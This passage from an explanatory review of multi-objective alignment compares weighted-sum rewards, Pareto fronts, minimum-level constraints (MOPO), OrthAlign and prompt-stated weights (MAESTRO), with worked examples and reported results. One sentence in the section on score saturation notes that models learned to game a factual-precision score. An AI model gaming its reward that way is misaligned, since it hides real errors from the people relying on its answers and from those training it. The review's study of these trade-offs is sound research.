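reward = (1 − w) × helpfulness + w × factuality

In FLAME, choosing pairs by a combined score of this kind worked about as well as choosing them by factual precision alone. However, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that weighted sums cannot reach some of the best trade-offs, which lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another.

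Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Factuality | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 10 − 8w |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 2 + 8w |

No weight gives B the highest score, even though B looks like a reasonable compromise because neither A nor C is better on both measures. When w is 0.5, A and C both score 6, and at any other weight one of them scores more.

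This is a problem only if the model must always give the same answer. A language model chooses its answers at random, so it can give A half the time and C the other half. It then averages 6 on both measures, which beats B.

The same reasoning works for any number of answers, because a policy's expected reward is linear in its answer probabilities:

expected reward = sum over answers of (probability × reward)

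Suppose one policy averages h1 for helpfulness and f1 for factuality, and another averages h2 and f2. Using the first policy with probability q and the second otherwise gives averages of q × h1 + (1 − q) × h2 and q × f1 + (1 − q) × f2. As q goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace the straight line between the two results. If every such mixture is allowed, the set of achievable results is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Through any point on the edge of a convex set, we can draw a straight line that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights for which no policy has a higher weighted sum than the one at that point. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves the general result for reinforcement learning and notes that convexity holds only when policies can be random.

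The claim by Bao and colleagues is therefore correct for restricted sets of models that exclude some mixtures. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with three fixed policies, one of which does not maximise any weighted sum of the objectives. A neural network of limited size may also be unable to imitate a mixture of two versions of itself, although a developer could keep both versions and pick one at random for each prompt.

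*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which the prompt x and the answer y are numbers from 0 to 1. For two pairs of rewards, DPO trained on labels from a weighted sum missed much of the Pareto front. For the first pair, e^x + √y − y and −sin x − y², the best answer moves smoothly from 0.25 to 0 as the weight shifts from the first reward to the second. Weighted sums can therefore reach the whole front for this pair, but each weight gives only one point on it.

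For the second pair of rewards, (x + y)² and log((1 + x) / (1 + y)), the weighted sum is always highest at y = 0 or y = 1. When x is 0, the answer y = 0.5 gets rewards of 0.25 and −0.41, and no weighting makes it the best answer. But choosing between 0 and 1 at random gets 0.5 and −0.35 on average, which is better on both rewards.

Each person asking receives either A or C, so a good average can still be a poor result for them. If every answer should be at least moderately accurate, B is the better choice. A single reward can also express this preference. If the reward is the lower of an answer's two scores, it is 5 for B and 2 for A and C. PPO can maximise this reward directly, and DPO can use it to label which answer in a pair is preferred.

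Bao and colleagues also object that a high score on one value can hide a serious violation of another. A large enough penalty prevents this. If helpfulness ranges from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 for a dangerous error outweighs any gain in helpfulness. But a fact-checker's false alarms then incur the same penalty, so the model may learn to leave out true information.

Without a KL penalty, a weighted sum can also be hard to control. In the example, the best policy always gives A if w is slightly below 0.5 and always gives C if it is slightly above. The KL penalty makes this change gradual. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and β is 2, raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the probability of C from 38% to 54%.

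### One weight for a medical question and a story

Choosing the weight is harder when different prompts call for different amounts of accuracy. Suppose a model gets a question about a drug dose and a request for a story, and has two possible answers to each:

| Prompt | Answer | Appeal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | plain and correct | 6 | 10 |
| Dose | polished, with an error | 9 | 6 |
| Story | imaginative | 9 | 3 |
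| Story | dull but true to life | 6 | 9 |

Suppose the reward is appeal + w × accuracy, where w is the weight on accuracy. The correct dose earns a higher reward than the wrong one only if w is above 0.75, and the imaginative story earns a higher reward than the dull one only if w is below 0.5, so no single weight favours both. With w at 0.6, a model that maximises this reward gives the wrong dose and tells the dull story.

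Convexity doesn't help here, because it concerns averages over all prompts. The correct dose and the imaginative story together average 7.5 for appeal and 6.5 for accuracy. The wrong dose and the dull story average 7.5 for both. The worse pair of answers therefore scores the same for appeal and higher for accuracy, so the pair we want isn't on the Pareto front. Requiring an average accuracy of at least 7 would rule out the pair we want and allow the other.

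The solution is to let the weight depend on the prompt, for example 1 for the dose and 0 for the story. Each answer still gets one number, and the program can apply the right weight when it scores answers for PPO or labels pairs for DPO. FLAME similarly made factuality pairs only for prompts that a model judged to need facts, though such judgements can be wrong.

Adjusting the weights on different objectives can't make up for a quality that none of them measures. For example, an answer about a drug may contain only true claims but omit an important warning. Its factual precision is already 100%, so putting more weight on precision won't add the warning.

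A score can also saturate. Suppose factuality is measured by the chance that a judge finds an answer more accurate than a rival. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, increasing the answer's lead from 0 to 2 points raises that chance from 50% to 88%, but increasing it from 4 to 6 points adds less than 2 percentage points. Correcting the last few errors therefore earns the model little extra reward. The model can also learn to game the score, as models did with factual precision. Song concludes that improving the judge often helps more than changing the training objective.

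### Setting a minimum level of factuality

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can set a minimum level for factuality and maximise helpfulness subject to it. Agnihotri and colleagues' method, MOPO, works in this way. It maximises the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer on one primary quality, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the corresponding chance for each secondary quality above a minimum. With one secondary quality, the solution is

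new probability ∝ reference probability × exp( (primary + λ × secondary) / τ )

where primary and secondary are an answer's chances of winning on each quality, and τ plays the role of β. The multiplier λ rises while the secondary quality is below its minimum and falls, though never below zero, while it is above. The constraint thus amounts to a weighted sum whose weight adjusts during training. Its advantage is that a minimum can be easier to choose than a weight.

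Agnihotri and colleagues did not know which minimums were achievable, so MOPO regularly resets each one to a fixed fraction of the level the model recently reached. This prevents a sudden drop, but the level can still decline gradually. If the fraction were 0.9 and the model fell to the minimum each time, a level of 0.60 would become 0.54 and then about 0.49.

Like DPO, MOPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs and no reward model, but it trains the model by imitation, giving more weight to the answers that the solution favours. PPO could use the same kind of constraint by checking the accuracy of its sampled answers and raising the weight on factuality whenever their average accuracy fell below the minimum.

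The test closest to factuality used summaries of Reddit posts. Separate reward models scored how well the summaries avoided hallucination and how faithful they were to the post. With Llama 3.1 8B, MOPO averaged 0.54 for avoiding hallucination and 0.52 for faithfulness over five runs. MODPO, a version of DPO for weighted rewards, averaged 0.46 on both, and PARM, which uses a reward model to steer the answer as it is written, averaged 0.44 and 0.55. Nobody checked the summaries against outside evidence, and a summary can be faithful to a false post.

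The other tests covered only helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. RLHF for helpfulness alone scored 0.76 on helpfulness, but −0.42 on humour and −0.23 on harmlessness. MOPO scored 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. This shows the danger of leaving a quality out of the reward, but not that a single reward can't include all three. MODPO did poorly on all three, at 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08. Since a constraint is in theory equivalent to a weighted sum, the gap between MOPO and MODPO probably reflects how well each method trained the model.

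### Keeping objectives from interfering

Training a model for one quality can undo earlier training for another because both change the same parameters. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with *OrthAlign*, which trains a model for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. After a stage, it splits the change in each parameter matrix into separate directions and finds those that matter least to what the model has just learned. It restricts the next stage's updates to those directions, using as many as it can without changing the earlier reward by more than a set tolerance.

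The researchers measured harmlessness on harmful requests, helpfulness by win rate on AlpacaEval, and truthfulness on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They used two starting models and two sources of helpfulness and truthfulness data:

| Model and data | Method | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| | OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
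| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | DPO | 51.9 | 72.9 | 66.5 |
| | OrthAlign | 91.3 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | DPO | 27.1 | 72.9 | 66.6 |
| | OrthAlign | 78.0 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | DPO | 39.2 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| | OrthAlign | 88.1 | 67.1 | 65.3 |

OrthAlign greatly improved harmlessness, but truthfulness was slightly lower than with ordinary DPO in three of four comparisons. Truthfulness was trained last, so the experiment tested whether that training would damage harmlessness and helpfulness. It did not test whether OrthAlign can protect truthfulness from later training for helpfulness, which matters more for factual reliability.

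The researchers also added the method to three kinds of preference training. In a test of two objectives with DPO, it raised harmlessness from 71.2 to 93.8 and helpfulness from 60.2 to 65.7. In principle it could also restrict PPO's updates, because it acts on the parameters and doesn't depend on the loss, but the researchers did not test this.

### Stating the weights in the prompt

A weighted reward normally requires a new training run for each set of weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used PPO to train one model that takes the weights from its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method, MAESTRO, combines the rewards using the stated weights. It also shifts training towards the weights for which the model currently does worst.

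Training MAESTRO from Llama 2 7B took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate PPO models, one for each set of weights in the test. MAESTRO matched or beat those models on the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. It also kept its lead over the other methods when Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with reward models not used in training. An earlier method, MO-ODPO, also puts the weights in the prompt but trains with online DPO.

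A developer could use such a model to ask for more accuracy on the drug question and more imagination in the story, without training two models. Someone would still have to choose the weights for each prompt, and extreme weights can change the response drastically. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness, but refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness.

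Lee and colleagues mainly tested helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They also tested whether summaries were faithful to Reddit posts, but their reward models for summary quality and faithfulness were nearly independent, so the two goals conflicted little. They did not check claims against outside evidence, so it is unclear how well a model trained this way would balance accuracy against appeal when the two conflict.
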